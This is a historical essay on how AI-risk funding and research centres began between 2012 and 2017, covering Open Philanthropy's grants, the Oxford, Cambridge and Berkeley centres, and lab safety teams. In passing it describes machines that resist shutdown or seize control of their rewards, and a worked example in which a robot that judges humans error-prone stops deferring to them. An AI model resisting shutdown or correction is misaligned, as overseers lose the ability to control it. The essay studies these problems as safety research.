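Holden Karnofsky published a long criticism of MIRI in 2012. Within five years he was directing tens of millions of dollars to work on AI risk. In *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, which Open Philanthropy published in September 2016, he described this change and dated most of it to between 2012 and 2015. The part about AI doesn't mention AlphaGo, although the account came out six months after the match in Seoul.

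### Looking for the experts' counterargument

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities. (GiveWell later created Open Philanthropy with Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures.) He found the subject fun to discuss and could follow the basic logic. But he took MIRI's lack of expert endorsements to mean that the experts had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to make them.

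He also disliked how MIRI's supporters argued. Most of those he met told him that MIRI's goal was so important that even an infinitesimal chance of success made MIRI the best charity. This resembles "Pascal's mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to harm an astronomical number of people if you refuse. You can't be certain that he's lying, so if you multiply the probability by the stakes, you pay. MIRI itself had coined the term and rejected such arguments, but for some time Karnofsky thought they were his main disagreement with its supporters.

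In 2011 Karnofsky began to suspect that he had found the missing counterargument. MIRI assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, which predicts the results of its possible actions, scores them and carries out the best one. Karnofsky thought people might build tools instead. If a manager asked how to shorten a hospital's waiting times, a tool would list options and their likely effects for the manager to choose from, whereas an agent would pick one and start reorganising the hospital. Omohundro's reasons for a machine to resist shutdown and acquire resources apply to agents, but not obviously to tools. None of the MIRI supporters Karnofsky asked could explain to his satisfaction why agents were more likely, while his friends in technical jobs often found the tool idea intuitive. He made the tool idea one of his main objections in 2012.

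### What changed his mind

His scepticism depended heavily on what he imagined the experts were thinking, so learning their actual views could change his mind. After he moved to San Francisco in 2013, the machine-learning researchers he heard about didn't seem to have concrete reasons for dismissing MIRI's concerns.

In January 2014 Open Philanthropy began a brief investigation of AI risk. It published notes of conversations that spring with the senior computer scientists Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon, Stuart Russell and Tom Dietterich. It wanted to know whether researchers had good reasons for doing so little about AI risk or were neglecting useful work. In June Open Philanthropy's Karnofsky wrote that he guessed they were neglecting useful work, and that if so he hoped to make the cause a priority.

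*Superintelligence* came out the following month. Karnofsky called its publication and reception his "most dramatic update", but he had already written that he was leaning that way. The reception also tested his old theory that experts ignored MIRI because of the distinction between tools and agents. If the theory were right, experts attacking the book should have used that distinction, and he didn't see any who did. He paused the investigation to wait for the Puerto Rico conference, and what he heard from it persuaded him that the strong hidden counterarguments didn't exist.

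That removed a reason for doubt but added no new evidence of danger. Karnofsky had never found much wrong with the basic logic, so it was enough to convince him by early 2015 that value alignment was a real problem. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the subject than Bostrom and the staff at MIRI.

He now worried instead that the book, the open letter and Musk's $10 million had persuaded so many other people that the cause no longer needed Open Philanthropy. The Future of Life Institute's grants competition gave him a way to find out. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at Baidu, helped Open Philanthropy review the first round of applications, and they found more good proposals than Musk's $6 million would cover. Musk had also required the institute to spend his money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. GiveWell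 explained that this made it practically impossible to use the whole budget if any project lasted only one or two years. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000, which paid for proposals that would probably not have been funded otherwise and made it easier to include short projects.

### Where deep learning came in

Deep learning and reinforcement learning were lesser reasons for Karnofsky's change of mind, but they mattered because they undermined his objection about tools.

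Karnofsky had assumed that tools would be easier to build than agents. But reinforcement learning produces systems that act, so an effective agent may come before an equally effective tool. He had also guessed that people would usually be able to inspect how an AI system reached its conclusions. That is extremely hard with deep learning, because what a network has learned is spread over very many weights. He had known he might be wrong on both points, but wrote that the excitement around these methods changed his mind about how likely he was to be wrong.

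AlphaGo would have been a good example of both problems, but so was DeepMind's Atari program, which was public by the end of 2013. The objection also didn't disappear completely. In August 2015, Open Philanthropy still thought it plausible that useful tools would come before agents, and that this would change the risks considerably.

Some of his other reasons had nothing to do with AI. He thought MIRI had become better run. He had studied the history of philanthropy and found more successes than he expected among ambitious projects that got little feedback along the way. He had also come to respect effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good, and many of the people worried about AI belonged to it. He acknowledged that his social circle had played a part, though a fairly minor one. One of his housemates was Nick Beckstead, who had worked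 at the Future of Humanity Institute before joining Open Philanthropy.

### A 10% chance within twenty years

In posts from May 2016, Karnofsky explained why AI would get more attention than most of the foundation's other causes. He introduced the term "transformative AI" for AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A system would count if it could do the work of scientists in developing some world-changing technology, or do most of the jobs that existed in 2016 at a similar cost. It wouldn't need to resemble a human mind or be good at everything. AI used for surveillance or weapons could also count if its effects were large enough.

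He put the probability of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would support that estimate, and highly confident that it would support one of at least 1%.

Karnofsky drew partly on surveys of experts. In the survey he considered most useful, leading researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human jobs. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. But he didn't trust these figures much, since he thought most respondents had answered off the cuff. He learned even less from trends in computer hardware.

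He relied mainly on long discussions with three friends who did AI research: Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. One big question was whether each intellectual skill would need its own specialised method, or whether a few general methods would work for most of them. If a few were enough, AI could improve quickly at many skills at once. Deep learning was evidence that general methods could work, because the same basic approach kept working on new problems.

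Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI for the foundation, listed Go among four areas of recent progress. The others were computer vision, speech recognition, and the spread of deep learning to other tasks such as Atari games, captions and translation. The list was based on what the advisers thought had impressed or surprised academic researchers, so it left out self-driving cars and the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* The advisers therefore did think AlphaGo was significant. But Karnofsky added that it was "debatable" whether its performance should have surprised anyone, given how much money and hardware DeepMind had used. He included it as "another case" of deep learning helping a machine to beat top humans. The list would have supported the same conclusion without AlphaGo.

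The three advisers also spent several months writing a document on "core open problems", meaning kinds of reasoning that people can do and that researchers had not managed to reproduce. Open Philanthropy invited three more early-career researchers to a meeting, and all six then worked on the document together. Karnofsky took several things from it:

- The list of problems wasn't obviously very long.
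- Many of the problems might share solutions, and better deep learning might solve a lot of them.
- None clearly required decades of trial and error, though some, such as learning from unlabelled data, could turn out to be very hard.

The group's combined estimates suggested a chance of at least 10%. Karnofsky thought one to three more breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough.

Karnofsky acknowledged the weaknesses of this method. The advisers were young, they were his friends, and they weren't a representative sample. They hadn't published the document, so outsiders couldn't check it. He told readers not to expect the post to convince them, but he did try to show that the number wasn't arbitrary. He said he would have gone below 10% if the list of problems had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower odds. He also gave no more than 5% to some other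 advances that might sound about as likely, such as meat grown from stem cells competing with ordinary meat within 20 years.

With that comparison, he was partly responding to his own earlier views. He still rejected Pascal's mugging, so he needed a probability that he could distinguish from a tiny one. A rough estimate of 10% was enough, even if he couldn't give a precise figure.

### Why the estimate changed the priority

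Karnofsky wrote that without the estimate, AI would probably still have been one of Open Philanthropy's causes, but a lower priority. Twenty years is soon for a foundation, because foundations often support a field for decades before it achieves much.

The estimate also weakened an argument that had previously put him off, which was that future AI would be so different from current systems that present research would be useless. This is much less convincing if the important systems might arrive within 20 years. (He had also heard about more technical problems that seemed worth working on in any case.)

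Open Philanthropy judged causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability. The case for importance was that the stakes were large enough to survive a 90% discount. Suppose that AI would matter 50 times as much as some reform of US policy, but has only a 10% chance of mattering within 20 years. It is still worth five times as much. If the chance were 0.1%, it would be worth a twentieth as much. (These numbers are invented.)

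Karnofsky expected AI to do more good than harm. He worried most about misuse, for instance by authoritarian governments or terrorists, and about accidents in which a capable system pursues a badly specified goal. He didn't think a catastrophic accident was very likely, since people would try to prevent one. He worried less about unemployment and inequality because he expected them to develop gradually, leaving time to respond.

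Karnofsky considered work on AI risk neglected because it received very little money. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had an annual budget of about $1 million in 2015. Musk was now concentrating on OpenAI, and Karnofsky knew of no other private funder of similar size. But some well-funded laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks, and he admitted that they might do everything Open Philanthropy had planned.

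His biggest doubt had long been whether the problem was tractable. By 2016 he could name problems researchers could start on, such as getting machines to learn what people value, preventing them from seizing control of their own rewards, and making them notice when a situation differs from their training. His example of reward tampering used DeepMind's Atari program, even though AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol less than two months earlier.

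To test the case, Open Philanthropy asked 35 AI researchers to talk, making a particular effort to find sceptics, and spoke to 25. Most were broadly supportive, and fewer were strongly sceptical than Karnofsky had expected. But most of the 25 had not spent much time on the question, and a few prominent people he suspected were highly sceptical declined to talk. The conversations are therefore better evidence that there was little organised opposition than that the experts agreed with him.

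He also published his reservations. Work done so far in advance might be futile, and accidents might be easy to prevent. Publicity could encourage exaggerated news stories and then premature regulation. He feared that his advisers and the effective altruism community formed an "echo chamber". The foundation would commit mostly staff time at first, because few projects were ready to fund, and it would review the decision after about a year.

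### The grants

Karnofsky warned that it could be a long time before Open Philanthropy gave large amounts for AI, but about three months later, in August 2016, the foundation awarded $5,555,550 over five years to Russell's centre at Berkeley. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described the grant as a result of the new priority.

MIRI had been making the case for work on AI risk for years, but Open Philanthropy gave it only $500,000 in 2016. It made the grant "despite strong reservations" about MIRI's research, whose quality it found hard to judge. The Future of Life Institute had received $100,000 in March 2016, the month of the Seoul match. Good Ventures' *Future of Life Institute — General Support* gives the institute's past work as the reason. Open Philanthropy says that a second $100,000, in 2017, was mainly to help the institute run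 another competition for technical research.

Some small grants funded work on strategy and policy. Open Philanthropy's *AI Impacts — General Support (2016)* (2017) records $32,000 for one such project. Another $199,000 went to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, for preliminary policy work led by Peter Eckersley (Longterm Wiki, *Electronic Frontier Foundation — Artificial Intelligence Scenarios and Social Impacts*).

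In 2017 the foundation turned to university researchers in machine learning. It first gave Percy Liang of Stanford $25,000 for time to discuss a possible grant, and then $1,337,600 to support him and three graduate students (Good Ventures, *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*). It gave Yoshua Bengio's institute $2.4 million (Open Philanthropy, *Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms — AI Safety Research*, 2017). Dewey (2017) explained the strategy in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*. He thought the world would cope better with the unexpected arrival of transformative AI if it already had a community of professionals who had spent years on the problem and criticised each other's work. By then he was giving the chance of transformative AI as more than 10% by 2036, so that the date wouldn't move back each year.

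The largest grant differed from the others because it established a partnership with OpenAI. OpenAI had asked for money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed $10 million a year for three years, with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, who would share oversight of its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on the money. The foundation wanted to be close to a laboratory that was trying to build transformative AI and doing leading research, and it thought only OpenAI and DeepMind clearly qualified. The foundation expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on safety if transformative AI came within 20 years. It had disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI widely, but OpenAI had since said it would keep some technologies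 private for safety reasons.

The table lists fourteen grants from these years. There were others, including support for the Future of Humanity Institute. For its last nine months, the table draws partly on Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2015 | Future of Life Institute (grants competition) | $1,186,000 | GiveWell |
| March 2016 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Good Ventures |
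| August 2016 | Center for Human-Compatible AI, Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2016 | MIRI | $500,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| November 2016 | Electronic Frontier Foundation | $199,000 | Longterm Wiki |
| December 2016 | AI Impacts | $32,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | OpenAI | $30,000,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| March 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford (planning) | $25,000 | Good Ventures |
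| May 2017 | Percy Liang, Stanford | $1,337,600 | Good Ventures |
| July 2017 | Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms | $2,400,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2017 | Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | $403,890 | Good Ventures |
| October 2017 | AI safety research, Berkeley | $1,450,016 | Good Ventures |
| October 2017 | MIRI | $3,750,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| 2017 | Future of Life Institute | $100,000 | Open Philanthropy |

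These grants add up to about $1.2 million in 2015, $6.4 million in 2016 and $39.5 million in 2017. The sharp increase after AlphaGo came mostly from a grant to OpenAI, which made up three-quarters of the 2017 total. Without it, the 2017 total is $9.5 million. Altman and Musk had decided to start OpenAI before AlphaGo played Fan Hui.

### What AlphaGo could have influenced

AlphaGo can't explain why Open Philanthropy took up AI risk, because the foundation had adopted the cause and promised its first grant by about May 2015. Karnofsky also says he changed his mind substantially about how soon to expect transformative AI "over the course of 2015", when hardly anyone outside DeepMind knew about the Fan Hui match.

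The decision to raise the priority in 2016 is harder to date. When Karnofsky announced it on 6 May, the advisers had been writing their document for several months and the foundation had been interviewing researchers for a couple of months, so some of this work must have overlapped with the *Nature* paper and the Seoul match. If Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt raised their odds after seeing AlphaGo, Karnofsky's estimate would have gone up too, but his posts would look much the same either way. He based his view on many unpublished conversations, so there is no way to compare the advisers' odds in December 2015 with their odds in April 2016.

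Personal ties may also have made the foundation's real reasons differ from its published ones. When it made its grant to OpenAI, Amodei and Paul Christiano worked there, advised Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei had also helped produce the estimate that made OpenAI look so important. Karnofsky had warned about this sort of echo chamber, though this doesn't show that the grant was a mistake.

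However, the foundation disclosed these relationships on the grant's page, and Karnofsky had already written about the influence of his housemates. Since he was willing to publish that, he had little reason to hide being impressed by AlphaGo, which would have been a respectable thing to admit in 2016. If AlphaGo had been one of his main reasons, he would probably have said so.

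## How did the university centres at Oxford, Cambridge and Berkeley begin?

In 2005, Oxford started a centre concerned with the long-term risks of AI. Cambridge announced two more, in 2012 and 2015, and Open Philanthropy funded a fourth at Berkeley in August 2016. Only the Berkeley centre was announced after the public had heard of AlphaGo, although the Oxford centre received its largest grant in 2018.

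### Oxford's institute turns to AI

Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, initially for three years. Sandberg, one of its researchers, writes in his history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that it is surprising the institute ever started, because academic funders prefer research with a track record and an obvious home discipline. James Martin, who thought this would be a "make or break century", provided the first funding through the Oxford school named after him.

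At first the institute worked mainly on subjects other than AI. Its first major project, which the European Union funded from 2006 to 2008, was on the ethics of human enhancement. The institute had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes had to study less relevant topics to bring in money. Eliezer Yudkowsky spoke at its 2008 conference on global catastrophic risks, but AI was only one of several topics there.

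The institute turned to AI largely because of a book Bostrom began in 2009. He started out writing about existential risk in general, but the chapter on AI kept growing until it became *Superintelligence*. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference specifically on AI, where an early manuscript of the book circulated. Demis Hassabis, who had just founded DeepMind, was one of the speakers. The institute then hired two technical researchers on AI safety, Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey, who later worked for Open Philanthropy.

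The institute began to change direction before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest in 2012, so neither deep learning nor AlphaGo can have caused the change. Sandberg writes that progress in machine learning in the 2010s surprised even insiders, but he presents it as partly vindicating a choice the institute had already made.

The institute's income is a better place to look for an effect. These are the main sums Sandberg lists:

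| Period | Source of money | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Martin School, for work on future technology | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| Before 2016 | Private individuals | £0.76 million |
| 2015 | Future of Life Institute's grants competition | $1.8 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
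| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

The first four rows total about £4.2 million over roughly a decade. The Amlin money was for research on risk in the insurance business. Sandberg says funding increased substantially after the success of *Superintelligence*. The 2015 competition alone brought in about as much as the Martin School gave for 2012 to 2014.

Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant was three times the total of the first four rows, and it came two years after the match in Seoul. The institute was already convinced that AI risk mattered, so AlphaGo could have contributed to the grant only by influencing Open Philanthropy, which had taken up the cause in 2015.

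### A taxi in Copenhagen

The first Cambridge centre began with a conversation in 2011. The philosopher Huw Price, who moved from Sydney to Cambridge that year, shared a taxi to a conference dinner in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder. According to the centre's own account (CSER, 2021), they talked about global catastrophic risk and how much more research it needed. They then met the astronomer Martin Rees, who had published *Our Final Century?* almost a decade earlier, and the three founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER).

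The founders announced the Cambridge centre in November 2012, earlier than the July 2013 date in Timelines Wiki's chronology. *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*, a progress report from the following year, explains that they had neither premises nor long-term funding at the time. Soon after the announcement, Price asked the Oxford institute about applying jointly for funding, and in January 2013 they sent a first application to the European Research Council. The centre's founding executive director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also came from the Oxford institute, where he had been the administrator.

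AI was one of CSER's main concerns from the start, but never the only one. Future of Life Institute's *Playing with Technological Dominoes* lists it alongside engineered viruses and unchecked climate change. The argument for the centre was that if people alive today have any responsibility to future generations, they should first make sure that those generations exist. That argument doesn't depend on progress in AI, and the conversation in the taxi also took place before AlexNet.

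### The Leverhulme Trust asks for something disruptive

Cambridge's second centre came out of a funding competition that wasn't specific to AI. On 10 December 2014 the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research, invited universities to propose new research centres and offered each winner up to £10 million over ten years. The trust asked for bold, "disruptive" thinking on a topic of significance to contemporary societies (*Leverhulme Newsletter Jan 2015*, 2015). Universities could choose the topic, but each could lead only one bid.

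That rule forced universities to choose early. An administrator at another university described the process in Fundermental's *Picking Winners* (2015). Academics there had a month and a half to submit three-page outlines, and ten groups submitted one. They weren't sure what the Trust meant by "disruptive thinking", and when the administrator phoned to ask, the question puzzled the staff. A panel from across the university then picked one proposal, and the administrator wrote to all ten groups with the result. The column first appeared on 17 March 2015, so the university had made its choice by then, and the winning group could start turning its outline into a full bid.

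If Cambridge followed a similar timetable, it chose AI about half a year before AlphaGo played Fan Hui. The proposal can't be much older than that, because the competition opened less than a month before the Puerto Rico conference and Ó hÉigeartaigh described the new centre as building on the agenda from that meeting. He developed the bid at CSER, with help from Cambridge's research centre for the arts, social sciences and humanities.

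The leaders of the planned branches came from the same network. Bostrom would lead the branch at Oxford, Stuart Russell the one at Berkeley, and Murray Shanahan the one at Imperial College London. Shanahan had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference. Price would direct the centre, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy.

The Leverhulme Trust's board chose to fund the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the end of 2015. Cambridge announced the award on 3 December, eight weeks before *Nature* published the AlphaGo paper.

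The Trust also funded centres for forensic science at Dundee, the design of new materials at Liverpool, and climate change mitigation at Sheffield (Leverhulme Trust, 2016). Trinity College Cambridge's *Pioneering intelligent futures* quotes the Trust's director, Gordon Marshall, who called the centres a "vote-of-confidence" in British researchers at a time when money for scholarship was short. He gave this, not AI risk, as the reason the Trust gave away £40 million. If Cambridge had picked a different proposal as its one bid, the Trust would presumably have spent the money on something else.

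AI was still relevant, since the proposal had to impress the judges, and by 2015 it was easier to argue that AI would matter to society. The day after the announcement, Ian Goldin, the director of the Martin School, described the field as "growing rapidly and gaining international attention and funding", according to the Oxford Martin School's *£10 million grant for research into impacts of machine intelligence* (2015). DeepMind was still keeping AlphaGo's match secret at that point, so the match wasn't the cause of this growth.

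### What the new centre would do

Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the grant's length was one of the most important things about it, because ten years of funding would let talented people expect lasting careers in the subject, which the smaller, shorter grants of the 2015 competition couldn't do. He expected about ten new research posts across the four universities.

The centre also had a broader remit than CSER's work on AI, which concentrated on catastrophic risk and superintelligence. It would study near-term problems as well, including autonomous weapons. In October 2016 it had seven projects planned for its first three years, including one on trust and transparency and one on policy and responsible innovation. Such a broad programme suits a funder that wanted many disciplines to work together, and it fits the mild tone of the January 2015 open letter. Nothing in these plans suggests that they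 were a response to AlphaGo.

### Hawking mentions Go

The centre opened on 19 October 2016, when AlphaGo was already famous. Stephen Hawking said in a speech that evening, printed in The Long and Short as *'Every aspect of our lives will be transformed'* (2016), that AI research was progressing rapidly. He gave two examples of recent landmarks, self-driving cars and "a computer winning at the game of Go".

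When the centre was announced ten months earlier, Ghahramani had illustrated the same point with image recognition, translation and driving. By the opening, Go had replaced two of those examples, but the centre and its £10 million were the same. Speeches at openings are therefore a poor guide to why institutions exist. Someone relying only on Hawking's speech could easily conclude that AlphaGo had helped bring the centre about.

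AlphaGo doesn't seem to have brought the opening forward either. When Ó hÉigeartaigh announced the grant in December 2015, he wrote that the first task was to hire an executive director, who would start in October 2016, and that research posts would probably begin in April 2017. The centre hired Stephen Cave, a philosopher and former diplomat, and opened in October 2016, as its founders had planned.

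Hawking linked the centre to a call for more research on the subject that he and a few others had made in 2014. He said, "I am very glad that someone was listening to me!"

### Russell's path to a centre of his own

Stuart Russell had been interested in the problem since the first edition of his textbook, but for a long time he was better known for the rest of the book. He became more active in the years before AlphaGo. In September 2013 he gave the keynote address at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that the Future of Humanity Institute hosted in Oxford. Five months later he discussed badly chosen rewards with GiveWell. In 2015 he helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, won one of the Future of Life Institute's grants and agreed to lead the Berkeley branch of the Leverhulme Centre. In *New Center for Human-Compatible AI*, Conn (2016) described him as an increasingly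 strong advocate for AI safety "in recent years".

By early 2016 Russell had a research programme but not much money for it. Open Philanthropy listed about $340,000 from the Future of Life Institute, $280,000 from the US military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million from the Leverhulme Trust. He would receive the Leverhulme money over ten years, and $150,000 a year is enough to pay for a few students but not a centre.

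### A machine that is unsure what people want

Russell's main technical idea was to build machines that don't start out knowing their goal. Omohundro's chess robot resists being switched off because it is certain that it should win games. A machine that tries to do what people want, but is uncertain what that is, has a reason to watch them, ask them questions and let them correct it.

Russell had already explored part of this idea in 2000, when he and Andrew Ng published a paper on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring the reward that would explain someone's behaviour.

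In June 2016 Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel extended it in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They pointed out that a robot shouldn't adopt the preferences it observes as its own. If it sees someone drink coffee every morning, it should learn to make coffee for her. They also dropped the assumption that the person behaves as if nobody is watching, since someone who knows a robot is learning from her can teach it.

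The paper describes a game with two players, a person and a robot. At each step the world is in some state s, the person takes an action aᴴ, the robot takes an action aᴿ, and both receive the same reward,

R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)

where θ stands for what the person wants. The person knows θ. The robot doesn't, and starts with only a probability for each value that θ might have. Both players try to make the total reward as large as possible, with later rewards counting for slightly less. Because they share the reward, the robot gains nothing by winning against the person. It does well only if she does.

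Whenever the person acts, the robot updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) = P(action | θ) × P(θ) / P(action)

So an action counts as evidence for a preference if people with that preference are especially likely to do it.

Suppose a robot is tidying Ruth's desk and finds a stack of old papers. It thinks there is a 90% chance that they are rubbish and a 10% chance that she wants to keep them. Throwing them away is worth +10 if they are rubbish and −40 if they aren't, and leaving them is worth 0. Then Ruth picks up a page and rereads it. The robot thinks she would do this 60% of the time if she wanted the papers, but only 10% of the time if she didn't. (All these numbers are invented.) The chance that she wants to keep them is now

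(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.06 / 0.15 = 40%

The table compares three things the robot could do. In the last one, it shows Ruth what it is about to do and accepts her decision.

| Action | Expected value at first | After she rereads the page |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the papers away at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 40 = −10 |
| Leave them alone | 0 | 0 |
| Let Ruth stop it | 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

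A glance from Ruth can make throwing the papers away a terrible choice instead of a good one, but letting her stop the robot is the best choice in both columns. This follows from the robot's uncertainty, so nobody had to program it in as a separate rule. If the robot were certain that the papers were rubbish, throwing them away at once and letting her intervene would both be worth 10, and the robot would have no reason to prefer letting her intervene. Later in 2016, the same four researchers applied this reasoning to a robot's off switch in *The Off-Switch Game*.

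The argument relies on Ruth knowing what she wants. Suppose she is careless and stops the robot half the time even when the papers are rubbish. Letting her intervene is then worth only 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5 at first, which is less than the 5 it gets from acting before she notices. So a robot that thinks people often make mistakes may stop deferring to them, which is dangerous if the robot is the one that is mistaken.

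Open Philanthropy's list of possible research topics for the centre included other difficulties, such as inconsistent human preferences, words like "health" and "death" that are hard to define precisely, and trade-offs between people who want different things. If two owners disagree about the papers, the robot can't decide whose preferences count just by learning more about each of them.

None of these difficulties comes up in Go, because the reward for winning captured exactly what DeepMind wanted from AlphaGo. A match between AlphaGo and a champion is good evidence that machines are getting more capable, but it poorly illustrates the problem Russell wanted to solve.

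### Why Open Philanthropy paid for a centre

Open Philanthropy could have supported Russell's own research without creating a new institution. It gave several reasons for preferring a centre:

- Researchers who were curious about AI safety would find it easier to learn about the subject and perhaps make a career of it.
- People already working on it could spend more of their time on it.
- A well-funded centre at a major university would help to establish the subject as a normal part of AI research.

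Open Philanthropy had also been studying how philanthropists build new academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new centres. It found Russell an easy choice because it knew of no other mainstream academic of comparable seniority who was as focused on the risks it cared about most. It also thought he communicated well and had a good reputation.

The other senior members came from several universities and included Dragan, Abbeel, the Berkeley psychologist Tom Griffiths, and Bart Selman of Cornell, who had helped organise the Puerto Rico conference.

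The grant, about $1.1 million a year, was large for the field but modest for the centre Russell had in mind. He estimated that a fully funded centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. Open Philanthropy understood that he wouldn't announce such a centre without substantial new money. He had also applied to the US National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years, but that competition was hard to win and its decision was still months away, so Open Philanthropy set the size of its own grant without waiting.

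The funder also published a forecast so that it could check its judgement later. It gave a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and would have a reasonably good reputation with at least one of the funder's technical advisers. That forecast is fairly cautious for a grant of this size, and it doesn't suggest that recent excitement drove the decision.

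### Did AlphaGo bring the Berkeley centre forward?

Open Philanthropy explained the grant at length without mentioning AlphaGo. Its reasons were about Russell and how academic fields grow, and all of them would have been equally good a year earlier. But the foundation made AI a higher priority in 2016, and only then began concrete discussions with Russell about a centre.

If AlphaGo affected the Berkeley centre, it most likely did so indirectly, by making Open Philanthropy's advisers expect advanced AI sooner. That might have changed the timing a good deal, since Russell was ready to start and lacked only the money. It might also have changed the centre's size, because a foundation that gave AI a lower priority could have funded a few more of his students instead of a centre.

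But there is no direct evidence for this chain of events, and the first step is the weakest because Karnofsky had already substantially changed his view of how soon AI might transform the world during 2015. Without the grant, Russell would still have had his Leverhulme branch and his earlier grants, and he would probably have kept looking for a larger sum. AlphaGo could at most have turned a small research group into a centre somewhat earlier.

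### What became of the centres

In January 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support for the Berkeley centre with $11,955,246 over another five years, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* (2021). The new grant was more than twice the size of the original and was for more research and student training.

In 2021 CSER held a panel to mark its tenth anniversary, which it dated from the taxi ride. Ó hÉigeartaigh was still its executive director. Price directed the Leverhulme Centre until October 2021, then stayed on as chair of its strategy group (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*).

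The Future of Humanity Institute, the oldest of the four centres and the only one that closed, grew to around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Its AI governance programme, which Allan Dafoe had started in 2017, became its largest team and left the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and in late 2023 it announced that it wouldn't renew the contracts of the remaining staff. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

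Sandberg blames "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator invented a unit of work, "the Oxford", equal to reading and writing the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg admits that his history isn't unbiased, and the faculty might tell the story differently. But money was clearly no longer the main constraint. The faculty's limited capacity for hiring and the later freeze left a large part of Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million unspent.

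## Where did the safety teams at DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain come from?

At the end of 2016, DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain (a deep-learning group within Google) had the equivalent of perhaps four to seven full-time researchers working on AI safety. Most had arrived that year, so the timing test can't rule out AlphaGo as a cause. But the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had talked about safety long before they hired anyone to work on it.

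### DeepMind's ethics board

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's founders, discussed the dangers of superintelligent machines in his 2008 doctoral thesis, two years before the company existed. DeepMind had no famous results in August 2010, when Hassabis, another founder, gave a public talk near San Francisco on approaches to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*.

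Google promised to set up an ethics board when it bought DeepMind, and Hassabis was still setting it up later in 2014, according to 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google*. The board met in August 2015, but two of the people there, Musk and Reid Hoffman, were backing OpenAI by December.

The companies kept the board's work secret. The public had heard of it only through a leak, and in January 2017 DeepMind still wouldn't say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The Guardian had asked several times over three years and got one answer on the record. There is good evidence that the board met once, but no public evidence that it changed anything DeepMind did, so it is more useful as a sign of what the founders were worried about in 2014.

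DeepMind was more open about its next venture of this kind. In *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, Legassick and Harding (2017) announced a unit to study the social effects of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Following health data controversy, Google’s DeepMind forms AI ethics unit* (2017) reported that the unit had eight staff and hoped to triple in size within a year. The article linked the launch to criticism of how DeepMind had used health data, not to Go.

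### The first safety researchers

DeepMind's technical safety work became visible in 2016, when Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They looked for learning methods that don't teach a machine to avoid being switched off.

According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), DeepMind probably had the equivalent of three to four full-time safety researchers at the end of 2016, most of whom had only just joined. OpenAI and Google Brain probably had 0.5 to 1.5, apparently each. These figures are rough, because the DeepMind estimate comes from anecdotes about hiring that the company hadn't confirmed, and many of the people involved split their time between safety and other research. MIRI had seven research fellows, so it was at least as big as the three laboratories' safety efforts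 combined.

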